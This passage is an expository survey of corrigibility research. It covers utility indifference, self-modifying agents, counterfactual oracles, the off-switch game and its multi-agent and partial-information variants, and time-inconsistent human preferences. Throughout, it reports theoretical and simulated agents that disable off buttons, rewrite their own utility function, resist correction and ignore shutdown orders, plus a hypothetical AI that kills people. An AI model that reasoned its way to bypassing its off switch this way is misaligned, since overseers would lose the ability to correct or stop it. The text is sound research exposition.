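The equivalence fails if the rover can interfere with the random number generator. A rover that is certain the power will stay on has no reason to do so. But an afternoon with power is worth up to 10, so a rover that values every power cut at 5 would try to prevent them, and one that values every cut at 15 would try to cause them. A fixed payoff for shutdown creates the same problem.

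The rover with fixed utilities must also never become certain that a power cut is coming, because all its actions would then be worth 5 and it would have no reason to prefer any of them. Designers can avoid this by choosing an event that the agent can never rule out. For example, suppose they want an AI to act as if an "on" signal will not reach a second machine, although it almost certainly will. They give the AI a constant utility unless random noise in the wire has overwritten the signal. Noise would almost never produce the "on" code, so the AI plans for a machine that stays off. When the code does arrive, there is still a tiny chance that noise produced it, and the AI can keep planning for that case.

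### Why the indifferent agent accepts bad bets

The correction term in the shutdown problem also changes the agent's utilities in a way that has the same effect as changing its probabilities. It sets the agent's utility if the button is pressed equal to the utility it expects if the button is not pressed. The agent therefore acts as though it believed the button would never be pressed, even if it can predict a press.

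If somebody offers this agent a bet that wins 1 unit if nobody presses the button and loses 100 units if somebody does, the agent accepts. With an even chance of a press, the bet loses 49.5 units on average. But the agent expects to gain 1 unit if nobody presses the button, and the correction makes up for any loss if somebody does. Telling the agent the true odds would not change its decision, because it already knows them. The example of the construction machines that nobody could stop involves the same kind of bet.

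If the agent can also influence the button, it can do stranger things, such as building an arm to press it whenever a coin lands tails. Armstrong's original detonator relies on a chance event outside the AI's control, which should prevent this. The AI would still bet everything it had that the explosion would not happen. It must also not learn the result in advance. If it worked out that the explosives were certain to go off, the correction would require the average utility of a set of worlds with zero probability, which means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong therefore recommended using a quantum measurement as the chance event, because nobody can predict its result.

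### Agents that ignore changes to themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studied a kind of ignorance that designers could build in unintentionally. Many models of agents assume that actions affect only the outside world. In the paper's model, each action also selects the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. An agent can change its future policy without editing code, as when a rover runs into a rock and damages its computer. A Q-learning robot that updates its table has not modified itself in this sense, because the same fixed rule still determines its action from everything it has observed.

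The agent rates an action a, after a history h, by

Q(h, a) = E[u + γV],

where u is the utility of the next step and V is the value of everything after it. Everitt and colleagues compare three versions, which differ in the utility function that scores the future and the policy that the agent expects to follow:

| Value function | Utility function that scores the future | Policy the agent expects to follow |
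|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Its present one |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have by then |

One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation the maximum score of 1.

Theorem 14 shows that typing the command is optimal for a hedonistic agent. The agent then expects a total utility of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9, and no amount of winning at chess could be worth more. At worst, it would care only about surviving and stopping anyone from changing the utility function back.

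A realistic agent would not type the command, because it would foresee that a player satisfied with any result wins fewer games. Theorem 16 shows that if the agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. Bill Hibbard proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that modifies itself only when this strictly increases its expected utility. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily. The theorem does not rule out an agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

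By Theorem 15, two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent have the same ignorant value, so an optimal ignorant agent may type the command or not. This indifference becomes dangerous when self-damage brings even a small benefit. Suppose the household robot earns 2 per step washing dishes, with γ = 0.9, and can earn 3 for one step by reaching into the running dishwasher, which will destroy its circuits. The realistic value of reaching in is 3, but the ignorant value is 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, because the robot counts on washing dishes forever afterwards. Carrying on as usual is worth only 20, so the robot reaches in.

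Teaching the robot about its circuits would not necessarily save it. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent whose model of the world includes self-modification could still maximise the ignorant value function. It would know that the water was about to destroy it but ignore this when calculating the value of its actions.

Realistic agents have a different drawback. They protect whatever goal they start with, so they will resist correction if the designers made a mistake in the utility function. They may also modify themselves to stop exploring, or to stop learning what their designers want, if exploring or learning would lower their expected utility. Designers want a correctable machine, and an agent that ignores changes to its goal has no reason to resist them, but it also has no reason to avoid harmful ones.

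### The wristband robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe five indifference methods, all meant to work even if nobody fully understands the agent's reward function. In their example, a robot works at the entrance to a concert where half the guests are too young to drink and two-thirds look the right age. The robot can give a guest a wristband, refuse one or ask for identification, which reduces its reward by 1. People check 1% of the guests it doesn't ask for identification, correct any mistake and reduce the robot's reward by 1. Later the robot works at the bar, where it gains 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each it serves to someone without.

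The robot gives wristbands to everybody because that earns it 0.99 per guest. Giving them only to guests who look old enough would earn it about 0.5.

One remedy, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call *effective disbelief*, is to make the reward constant unless a person checks the guest. The robot then acts as if people check everyone. If a guest looks too young, giving a wristband leads to a fine and no drink two times in three, and to a sale one time in three, for an average of −1/3. Refusing averages 0, because when the guest turns out to be an adult, the later sale makes up for the fine. So the robot refuses. If the guest looks old enough, giving a wristband averages 1/3 and refusing still averages 0, so the robot gives the wristband.

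This works only if the robot cannot tell in advance which guests people will check. If it saw that the inspectors had gone home, nothing it did could change its reward, and it would have no reason to refuse children.

Another method, the *policy counterfactual*, bases the reward for a drink on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had asked everyone for identification. Handing out extra wristbands therefore does not change the reward. But the real wristbands no longer control the robot, which is a problem if people want to use them to give it instructions. For that case, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a *causal counterfactual*, which sets the reward using the results of the human checks. The robot cannot influence these results, but it still serves drinks according to the wristbands it sees.

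They also extend the correction term to any switch from one reward function or policy to another. The changed target in Safe-Sarsa amounts to a correction of this kind. These corrections are unstable, however, because an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting them from its own code. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a slight change to the formula to make them more stable.

### An oracle that expects no readers

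An *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions. It can still affect the world through its answers, for example by predicting that a share price will rise and so persuading people to buy. Rewarding it for accuracy therefore also rewards self-fulfilling predictions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

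After the oracle answers, a random event called an *erasure* occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what happens, compares it with the answer and gives the oracle a score. The rest of the time, the oracle receives 0 and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer and S could be −(F − o)². The best answer under this score is the expected value of F given an erasure, so the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. As with the rover, the reward is constant in all the cases that the designers want it to ignore.

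Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company earned between 0 and 25. If the prediction was public, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones. A network rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions could have predicted 10.5 for this company and been exactly right, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

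A counterfactual oracle may therefore be wrong about the world its readers live in. This is less of a drawback for warnings because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes, people who ask about future dangers want predictions they can prevent from coming true. The paper also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the oracle uses for planning.

The oracle must not know in advance whether people will read its answer. If it knew they would, it would receive 0 whatever it wrote and have no incentive to answer accurately. The design also fails if people respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle may then predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer, which brings back the self-fulfilling predictions. The automatic system must resist manipulation too, since it sees the hidden answers. It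 must also be able to settle the question, so if people ask whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment after an erasure.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argued that the counterfactual oracle design amounts to a familiar way of training a predictor. That year Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best suggestions for the counterfactual version asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves.

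Replies to *Contest*, the original announcement, raised an objection to such questions. Suppose people ask the oracle to predict next year's best research articles. In the world where nobody reads the answer, a hostile AI might emerge that year and write some of the articles to manipulate readers in the world where people do read it. One reply noted that the AI would have to sacrifice something in its own world to gain influence in the other. Another suggested that people stop using oracles for a while after each erasure, which would at least prevent messages from passing back through a chain of oracles.

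### Moving an interrupted robot into a simulation

Riedl and Harrison proposed a button that transfers the robot's control program to a virtual copy of its surroundings. After a press, the program receives images from the simulation and its commands move a virtual body, while a person can steer the real body to safety by remote control. The program continues its task and keeps earning reward, so it never learns to associate the button with lost reward. The button can also work every time, whereas Orseau and Armstrong's scheme requires the robot to ignore some presses while it learns.

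Returning to the real world is harder, because the robot may lose reward on its way back to work. Riedl and Harrison therefore run two copies of the agent. One controls the real body but doesn't learn, while the other stays in the simulation and keeps learning. When the real body reaches a state that gives the highest reward the robot has received so far, the program transfers what the simulated copy has learned and deletes that copy.

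They tested the method on a small grid where a Q-learning agent earned 10 points per step on one square and lost 1 per step elsewhere. Under ordinary interruptions, the agent learned to disable the button and scored 9,945. With the simulation, it left the button alone and scored 9,967, the maximum, although its real body spent 263 of the 1,000 steps under remote control or on its way back. When they left out the two-copy return, moved the button and removed the penalty for being on other squares, the agent disabled the button every time.

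The theorem that Q-learning is safely interruptible treats an interruption as a change of policy. The program probably treated remote control as something that happened in the environment, which would explain why the first result may look inconsistent with the theorem.

The robot must not be able to tell the simulation from reality. It may learn to avoid the button if its task is harder in the simulation, or to get itself interrupted if the task is easier. A grid is much easier to copy perfectly than a busy kitchen. Riedl and Harrison have no proof that the method always works, and they say it offers no guarantee if the robot can inspect or change the code that switches its inputs.

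## Machines that are uncertain about their own goal

Designers can also give a machine a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot whose only goal is to do what its owner wants, but which doesn't know exactly what that is. A person reaching for the switch is then evidence that the robot is about to make a mistake.

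In the game, the robot is considering an action and moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can *defer*, which means announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. Both receive the same payoff.

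Suppose the household robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. It estimates a 60% chance that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 10, and a 40% chance that its owner needs them, in which case the loss is 20.

| | Papers are rubbish (60%) | Owner needs them (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw them out at once | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
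| Defer to an owner who never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to an owner who errs 10% of the time | 9 | −2 | 4.6 |

The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is the value of deferring minus the value of the best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0},

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. With an owner who never errs, Δ is 6 − 0 = 6.

By Theorem 1, Δ is never negative if the human is rational, meaning that the human allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Compared with acting at once, deferring avoids the harm in the bad cases, here 0.4 × 20 = 8. Compared with switching off, it keeps the benefit in the good cases, here 0.6 × 10 = 6. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts, and neither can be negative. If the robot gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes, even if it is 99% sure the action is good, both amounts are positive and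 deferring is strictly the best choice.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the theorem to the standard result in decision theory that free information never has a negative expected value for someone who can choose how to use it. The robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive or negative, which is all it needs to know.

The robot must also believe that the human's decision depends on U. If lightning were equally likely to trip the switch whatever the papers were worth, waiting would give the robot a mixture of −2 and 0, which is worse than switching off. Similarly, utility indifference leaves an agent at best neutral about its switch, because it learns nothing from the press about whether its goal is right.

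An agent in a Markov decision process can usually replace the possible reward functions with their average without changing its behavior. This works only if the agent can't learn more about its reward. A robot that treated the papers as simply worth −2 would switch itself off and miss the 6 units it could gain by asking.

### When the human makes mistakes

If the owner gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether or not the papers are rubbish, deferring is worth 4.6 and the robot still asks. It would ask any owner who is wrong less than about 43% of the time.

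Now suppose the robot is 99% sure that the papers are rubbish. Throwing them out is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7. Asking the same owner first is worth 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × 2 = 8.89, so the robot bypasses the switch. On average, asking would prevent 0.18 units of harm but block 0.99 units of benefit. At this level of confidence, the robot asks only if the owner errs less than about 2% of the time.

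Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, showed that this kind of comparison works for any set of beliefs. The robot needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average benefit if it is, the average harm if it isn't, and how often the human decides correctly in each case. Acting beats deferring when the benefit that the human would wrongly block exceeds the harm that the human would rightly prevent. (The main theorem as printed has the wrong probability in one term, but the proof has the right one.)

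The two kinds of human error affect the robot's decision differently. Suppose the owner never stops a good action but misses 10% of the bad ones. Deferring is then worth 9.88 to the confident robot, compared with 9.7 for acting, so it defers. If the owner catches every bad action but also stops 10% of the good ones, deferring is worth only 8.91, so the robot acts without deferring. A confident robot therefore has more reason to avoid an overcautious supervisor than a lax one, although many people would want a supervisor to be cautious.

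Wängberg and colleagues treat a human who makes mistakes as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function, so that the game fits standard game theory. Benavoli and colleagues object that it is unrealistic to model people as trying to minimise their own utility. The objection doesn't affect the calculation, because the human has only two options and a wrong choice has the same result whatever caused it. But the model leaves out how the robot learns what the human wants.

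By Corollary 1, deferring is optimal for a robot that is certain of U only if the human never errs, and even then it is no better than doing the right thing at once. If the robot is certain that the papers are rubbish, throwing them out is worth 10 and asking the fallible owner is worth 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

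Adults also make mistakes, but they are less likely to make costly ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also study a *noisily rational* human, who allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)).

This is softmax choice between the action and switching off, and a larger β means more errors. With β = 5, the human allows an action worth 10 about 88% of the time and one worth −20 about 2% of the time. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then by Theorem 2

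Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction).

Here π′(U) measures how much the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and a correction is a human decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections depend on the action's value, and the second is what it would lose if they came at random.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact point where the two terms balance. The robot defers if and only if

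|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

With σ = 10 and β = 5, the limit is 10, so a robot that expects an action to be worth 8 will ask first. If the robot learns more and σ drops to 5, the limit drops to 2.5, so if it still expects the action to be worth 8, it will go ahead without asking.

### The price of doubt

A robot with no idea what people want can't pick out an action worth proposing, so designers can't just maximize its uncertainty to make it defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated how much value a robot produces when it has noisy evidence about a customer's preferences. It produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating its uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

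It is easier to make the opposite mistake and leave out uncertainty, since many machine-learning models give only a single best estimate. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first tells the robot some preferences, and the robot uses them to estimate the human's utility function before deciding whether to defer. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot will defer only if it accounts for its uncertainty about that estimate. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should not build such robots from models that give only point predictions. Even a robot that accounts for its uncertainty may not defer, as in the example of the robot that is 99% sure.

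The game belongs to a wider framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), Freedman and Gleave showed that the robot can stop deferring if the game has more than one round, if the human is not fully rational or if giving feedback takes time or effort. For example, asking an owner who never errs is worth 9.9 to the robot that is 99% sure, only 0.2 more than acting. If the interruption takes up owner time worth 0.3, the robot shouldn't ask. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to use scarce human attention, without assuming that the machine is uncertain about people's preferences.

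### A robot that has learned all it can

The robot also learns from every answer its owner gives, so it may eventually have no reason to ask. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who gives a robot a series of orders. The robot infers the human's preferences from these orders and decides each time whether to obey. Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. If the human sometimes errs, this robot obeys less often as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for the human.

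If the robot's model is correct, this is good for the human. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when the car is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. The robot eventually gains more by disobeying people who often make mistakes, although it takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are less reliable evidence.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn only from the human's decision, and that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Suppose the robot that is 60% sure about the papers could disable its switch and watch which papers its owner uses. If this reduces the payoff by 0.5 units and reveals the answer for certain, the plan is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5. Asking an owner who errs 10% of the time is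 worth only 4.6, so the robot disables the switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore makes deference depend on three conditions: the robot's uncertainty is well calibrated, the human's interventions are informative, and the robot has no other source of the same information.

Yudkowsky and others at MIRI call the general difficulty the problem of *fully updated deference*. Once a robot has learned everything it can about people's preferences, it has no further reason to defer to them. Even before then, if it can foresee that it will one day know enough to manage without people, it has a reason to avoid being switched off.

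This would be harmless if the robot always ended up with the right goal, but a learning robot can be uncertain about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that hands out drugs to maximise people's inner satisfaction. Its programmers assume that if it does something alarming, they can correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. But their complaints can change only its choice of drug, not the mistaken instruction to maximise satisfaction.

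The blogger Scott Alexander gives a similar example in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and its best guess is blue. People try to shut it down, and argue that if they survive they will fill the universe with things they like, many of them in their favourite colour. The AI asks what that colour is. When they answer "red", it kills them and makes red paperclips.

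Alexander also published an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. Russell replied that an AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero at the start. If it started with a broader set of possible goals, it would act cautiously and ask permission. It would even ask before continuing to observe people, unless it was sure that this was harmless. Russell added that a small error might not matter. If the AI's final goal gave people 99.9% of the value that their true preferences would, they would probably still be much better off than on their own.

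Yudkowsky answered that an AI will stop asking about its goal once more evidence isn't worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can prepare for that moment. He expects that any learning rule people currently know how to write would leave the AI with a goal so far from human values that pursuing it would destroy everything people care about. An AI with a perfect rule would never need correction, but one whose programmers had left out a line of code would not let them add it.

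According to Alexander, the disagreement is about whether an AI could form a wrong model of human preferences that nothing can correct. Yudkowsky's claim about every known learning rule is a prediction, and the exchange contains no proof of it. Russell's 99.9% is also an assumption. That figure measures error by how much value people lose, which designers can't easily check in advance. A description of human preferences that leaves out one important thing might lead to a very large loss.

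They also disagreed about whether anyone can build such an AI. Alexander argued that modern training, which rewards successful behaviour and adjusts the system to produce more of it, has no obvious place for uncertainty about goals. Russell replied that this applies only to deep learning, and that future systems might combine it with methods that are easier to program.

### When the robot's model is wrong

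Milli and colleagues tested what happens when a robot has the wrong idea of what people could care about. In their simulations, a person's preferences depend on ten features of each option, and the robot's model may omit some of these features or include irrelevant ones. A robot with irrelevant features obeys more than it should at first but eventually does better than one that obeys every order. A robot with missing features obeys too little and can do worse than one that always obeys. Giving a robot too many features is therefore safer than giving it too few.

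They also propose a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing a feature the owner cares about. The robot obeys the first ten orders without question and checks whether its model can account for each one. For example, the owner might choose a route that is exactly halfway between two others in both price and time. No weighting of price and time makes it better than both, so the owner may care about something else, such as the scenery. If the robot finds too many orders like this, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were.

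The check can't catch every error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that mistakes two different actions for the same one. The human always orders the better action, and the robot thinks it has predicted every order correctly. When it starts to act on its own, it always performs the worse one. If the better action is shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown orders forever.

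Carey's main example is a simple programming error. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The human knows which value is correct and gives the robot an order. But one robot in ten has a plus sign instead of a minus sign in its reward function, so it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders. The result is a loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, or 2.5 on average. The most anyone can gain is 2, so people would be better off without the robot.

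An off switch doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to obey it. The faulty robot is uncertain about what the human wants and learns from each order, but every possibility it considers favours carrying on. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. The average value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Even this protection fails if the robot can find a route that avoids the place where the switch works.

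None of this contradicts Theorem 1, which assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are correct. But people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake, and the theorem offers no guarantee in that case. Carey calls it "no substitute for a working shutdown button" and recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module. Carey thinks this is feasible within the same framework but doesn't provide a design.

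Small errors in the robot's model of human behaviour may matter too. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) found that methods for inferring preferences are highly sensitive to many plausible errors of this kind.

### When the human knows less than the robot

In the original game the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave the human and the robot different information. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and has version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The robot has a piece of code for the job, written for either the old version or the new one. The person knows only the version and the robot knows only the type of code. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

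| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always asks, the person should say no on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and yes on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The robot does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even a robot that shares the person's goals exactly and knows the person is rational should sometimes bypass the switch.

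Garber and colleagues prove that a robot loses nothing by always deferring to a person who knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the robot defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the robot should always ask before running its code. If the person sees the whole number, the robot should run one type of code without asking, so that the person can infer from being asked that it has the other type. The person can then use the extra digit to make better decisions about that type.

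Better communication can solve the problem. If the robot could say which code it had, the person could make the right choice every time, for an average of 2, and the robot could always ask. But a limited increase in communication can backfire. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which allowing the robot one more possible message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

A person may also fail to consider why the robot is asking. Garber and colleagues show that giving such a person more information can make the outcome worse, so even a robot that shares the person's goals might have a reason to keep the person less informed.

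In all these games, bypassing the switch benefits the person, because the robot's goal is correct by assumption. But a robot with the wrong goal might behave in the same way, which is a problem for a supervisor. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* avoids this problem by putting deference above the task in an adapted version of the game, so the robot doesn't need to be uncertain about people's preferences. In the file example, a robot that always deferred but couldn't describe its code would earn 1 instead of 1.75.

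### More than one robot

Robots that would each defer to humans when alone may not defer when they interact. In an earlier draft of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues give the example of two countries whose AI systems detect a threat to undersea internet cables. Each system can act, wait for human approval or shut down. If one system shuts down, the other is effectively alone and would wait, because waiting is worth 5 and acting is worth 4. If both wait, the countries coordinate and each gets 6, whereas a system that acts while the other waits gets 4. But if the other system acts, waiting is worth 2 and acting is worth 3. So both systems will wait if each expects the other to wait, but they will both act, and get 3 each, if each expects the other to act.

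The countries in this example are rivals, but deference can also fail without rivalry. Agrawal and colleagues also studied two agents that receive the same payoff but may have different beliefs about it. If the value of both acting is the sum of the values of each acting alone, agents that defer individually also defer as a group. Otherwise, this guarantee can fail. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) covers earlier, simpler cases, in which the agent is uncertain only about which of two actions the human prefers and whether the human will choose rationally.

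## Inconsistent agents: reversed plans and circular preferences

The human in the off-switch game may give the wrong answer, but has fixed preferences. Real people's preferences are less stable and can contradict each other. Many people decide in the evening to get up early, then change their minds in the morning. Some prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A machine that serves such people has to learn their preferences and also decide which of them to serve.

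### When a plan reverses

A reversed plan is a sign of time inconsistency only if the agent has learned nothing new since making it. Someone who picks tea instead of coffee one morning in ten may just be choosing noisily. Impatient people aren't necessarily time-inconsistent either, since they may want rewards soon and still keep to every plan they make.

The usual kind of discounting, by a constant factor γ, is called *exponential*. It can produce extreme impatience but never a reversal. If γ is 0.5 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the agent takes $100 now. Delaying both payments by 30 days multiplies both values by γ³⁰, so the agent still prefers the $100. It waits for the larger sum only if 1.1 × γ is more than 1, whatever the date.

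*Hyperbolic discounting* divides a reward by a number that grows steadily with the delay. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a reward d days away keeps 1/(1 + d) of its value:

| When the $100 is available | Value of $100 | Value of $110 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 55 |
| In 9 days | 10 | 10 |
| In 30 days | 3.23 | 3.44 |

A month ahead, this agent plans to wait for the $110. Once the $100 is less than nine days away, it prefers to take the $100. The preference reverses because waiting one more day doubles the divisor if the $100 is available now, but only raises it from 31 to 32 if the $100 is a month away.

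In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) worked out exactly which ways of discounting are consistent. Suppose that at each time k an agent gives a weight to the reward at every later date. The agent never reverses a plan, in any environment, if and only if its weights at time k are a constant multiple of the weights it gave to the same dates at the start. Multiplying all the weights by one number leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. If the ratio between the weights of two dates shifts, there is always a pair of rewards that the agent will rank one way before the shift and the other way after.

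If the discount weights depend only on the delay, only exponential discounting is time-consistent. This special case goes back to Strotz (1956), *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*.

### From Strotz to present bias

Strotz, an economist, argued that people who are free to reconsider a spending plan generally won't stick to it, even if everything turns out as they expected. People who don't notice this problem become spendthrifts, but those who do can *precommit* by removing their later options or attaching a penalty to them. They can also choose only among plans that they will actually follow. The paper's epigraph comes from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up and to ignore him if he begs for release. Strotz gave an example of precommitment from his own life: he took his nine-month salary in twelve instalments, although he could have used the interest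 he gave up.

The psychologist George Ainslie took up the problem two decades later in *Specious Reward* (Ainslie, 1975). He found that economists had long noticed that people neglect the future but had speculated little about why, while Freud and his successors had described impulses without giving rules for when people act on them. Experiments on animals and people then led psychologists to conclude that discounting is roughly hyperbolic.

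Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, used a simpler formula, which gives full weight to rewards now and a weight of βδᵗ to rewards t periods away. The δ term is ordinary exponential discounting, and a β below 1 further reduces the weight of every reward that isn't immediate. Laibson argued that assets that are hard to sell quickly, such as houses and pensions, help people precommit. More than two-thirds of American households' $28.5 trillion in domestic assets at the end of 1994 were of this kind, though people also have other reasons to own a house.

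In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin named this pattern *present bias*. They suggest that nearly everyone asked in February would choose seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 over eight hours on April 15, but that on April 1 most people would put the work off. A β of 0.8 with no other discounting produces this reversal, because the two options count as 5.6 and 6.4 hours in February but as 7 and 6.4 hours on April 1.

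Even slight impatience from one day to the next is hard to reconcile with exponential discounting. In *Present Bias* (2015), O'Donoghue and Rabin consider someone who cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow. Under exponential discounting, this compounds over a year to 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026, so the person would have to care roughly 40 times as much about today as about the same day next year. They also warn against seeing present bias everywhere. People who keep buying snacks in small packets may be guarding against temptation, or they may keep wrongly predicting that they won't want more. Some apparent discounting may come from poor foresight rather than from preferences.

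### Alice, Beth and the donut shop

An inconsistent agent's behavior depends on both its discount function and how it expects to choose later. A *naive* agent assumes that it will later rank its options as it does now. A *sophisticated* agent correctly predicts its later choices, including those that go against its current preferences.

Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people looking for lunch, Alice and Beth, and use their paths to test whether a program can infer an agent's type. Both prefer a vegetarian cafe to a donut shop when they set out. The short road to the cafe passes a donut shop, and a longer road avoids it. Another donut shop is slightly closer to where they start.

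Evans and colleagues give each restaurant one utility on arrival and another a step later. Suppose a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −8 a step later, while a meal at the cafe is worth 6 each time. The nearer donut shop is three steps away and the one on the short road is four. The cafe is six steps away by the short road and eight by the long one. With a discount of 1/(1 + d), the options are worth:

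| | At the start | At the door of the donut shop on the short road |
|---|---|---|
| Donut at the nearer shop | 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.90 | |
| Donut on the short road | 10/5 − 8/6 = 0.67 | 10 − 8/2 = 6 |
| Cafe by the short road | 6/7 + 6/8 = 1.61 | 6/3 + 6/4 = 3.5 |
| Cafe by the long road | 6/9 + 6/10 = 1.27 | |

Alice is naive, so she sets off along the short road expecting to reach the cafe. One step before the donut shop she still prefers the cafe, by 2.7 to 2.33, but at the door she goes in. Beth is sophisticated and foresees this, so she takes the long road. If the long road were closed, she would expect the short road to end in a donut worth 0.67 and would go straight to the nearer donut shop, where a donut is worth 0.90. If the cafe's meal were twice as good, it would be worth 7 at the donut shop's door, and both would walk past.

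O'Donoghue and Rabin show that sophistication reduces procrastination over unpleasant tasks but can make people take a pleasure too early. Suppose a bottle of wine is worth 4 if drunk this year, 6 next year and 10 the year after, and its owner halves the value of anything not immediate. If the bottle is still unopened next year, drinking it at once will be worth 6 and waiting only 5, so the owner will drink it then. A sophisticated owner foresees this and drinks the wine this year, because 4 now is more than half of 6. A naive owner expects to hold out for the 10, which is worth 5 today, so waits a year before giving in and gets 6 instead of 4.

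Most people seem to be in between. They pay for alcohol clinics and savings clubs, which would be pointless for someone who foresaw no temptation, but they also repeatedly predict that they will start a diet tomorrow.

### Which preference should a helper serve?

An assistant that plans Alice's route has to choose which of her preferences to follow, because she prefers the cafe at the start but the donut when she reaches the donut shop's door.

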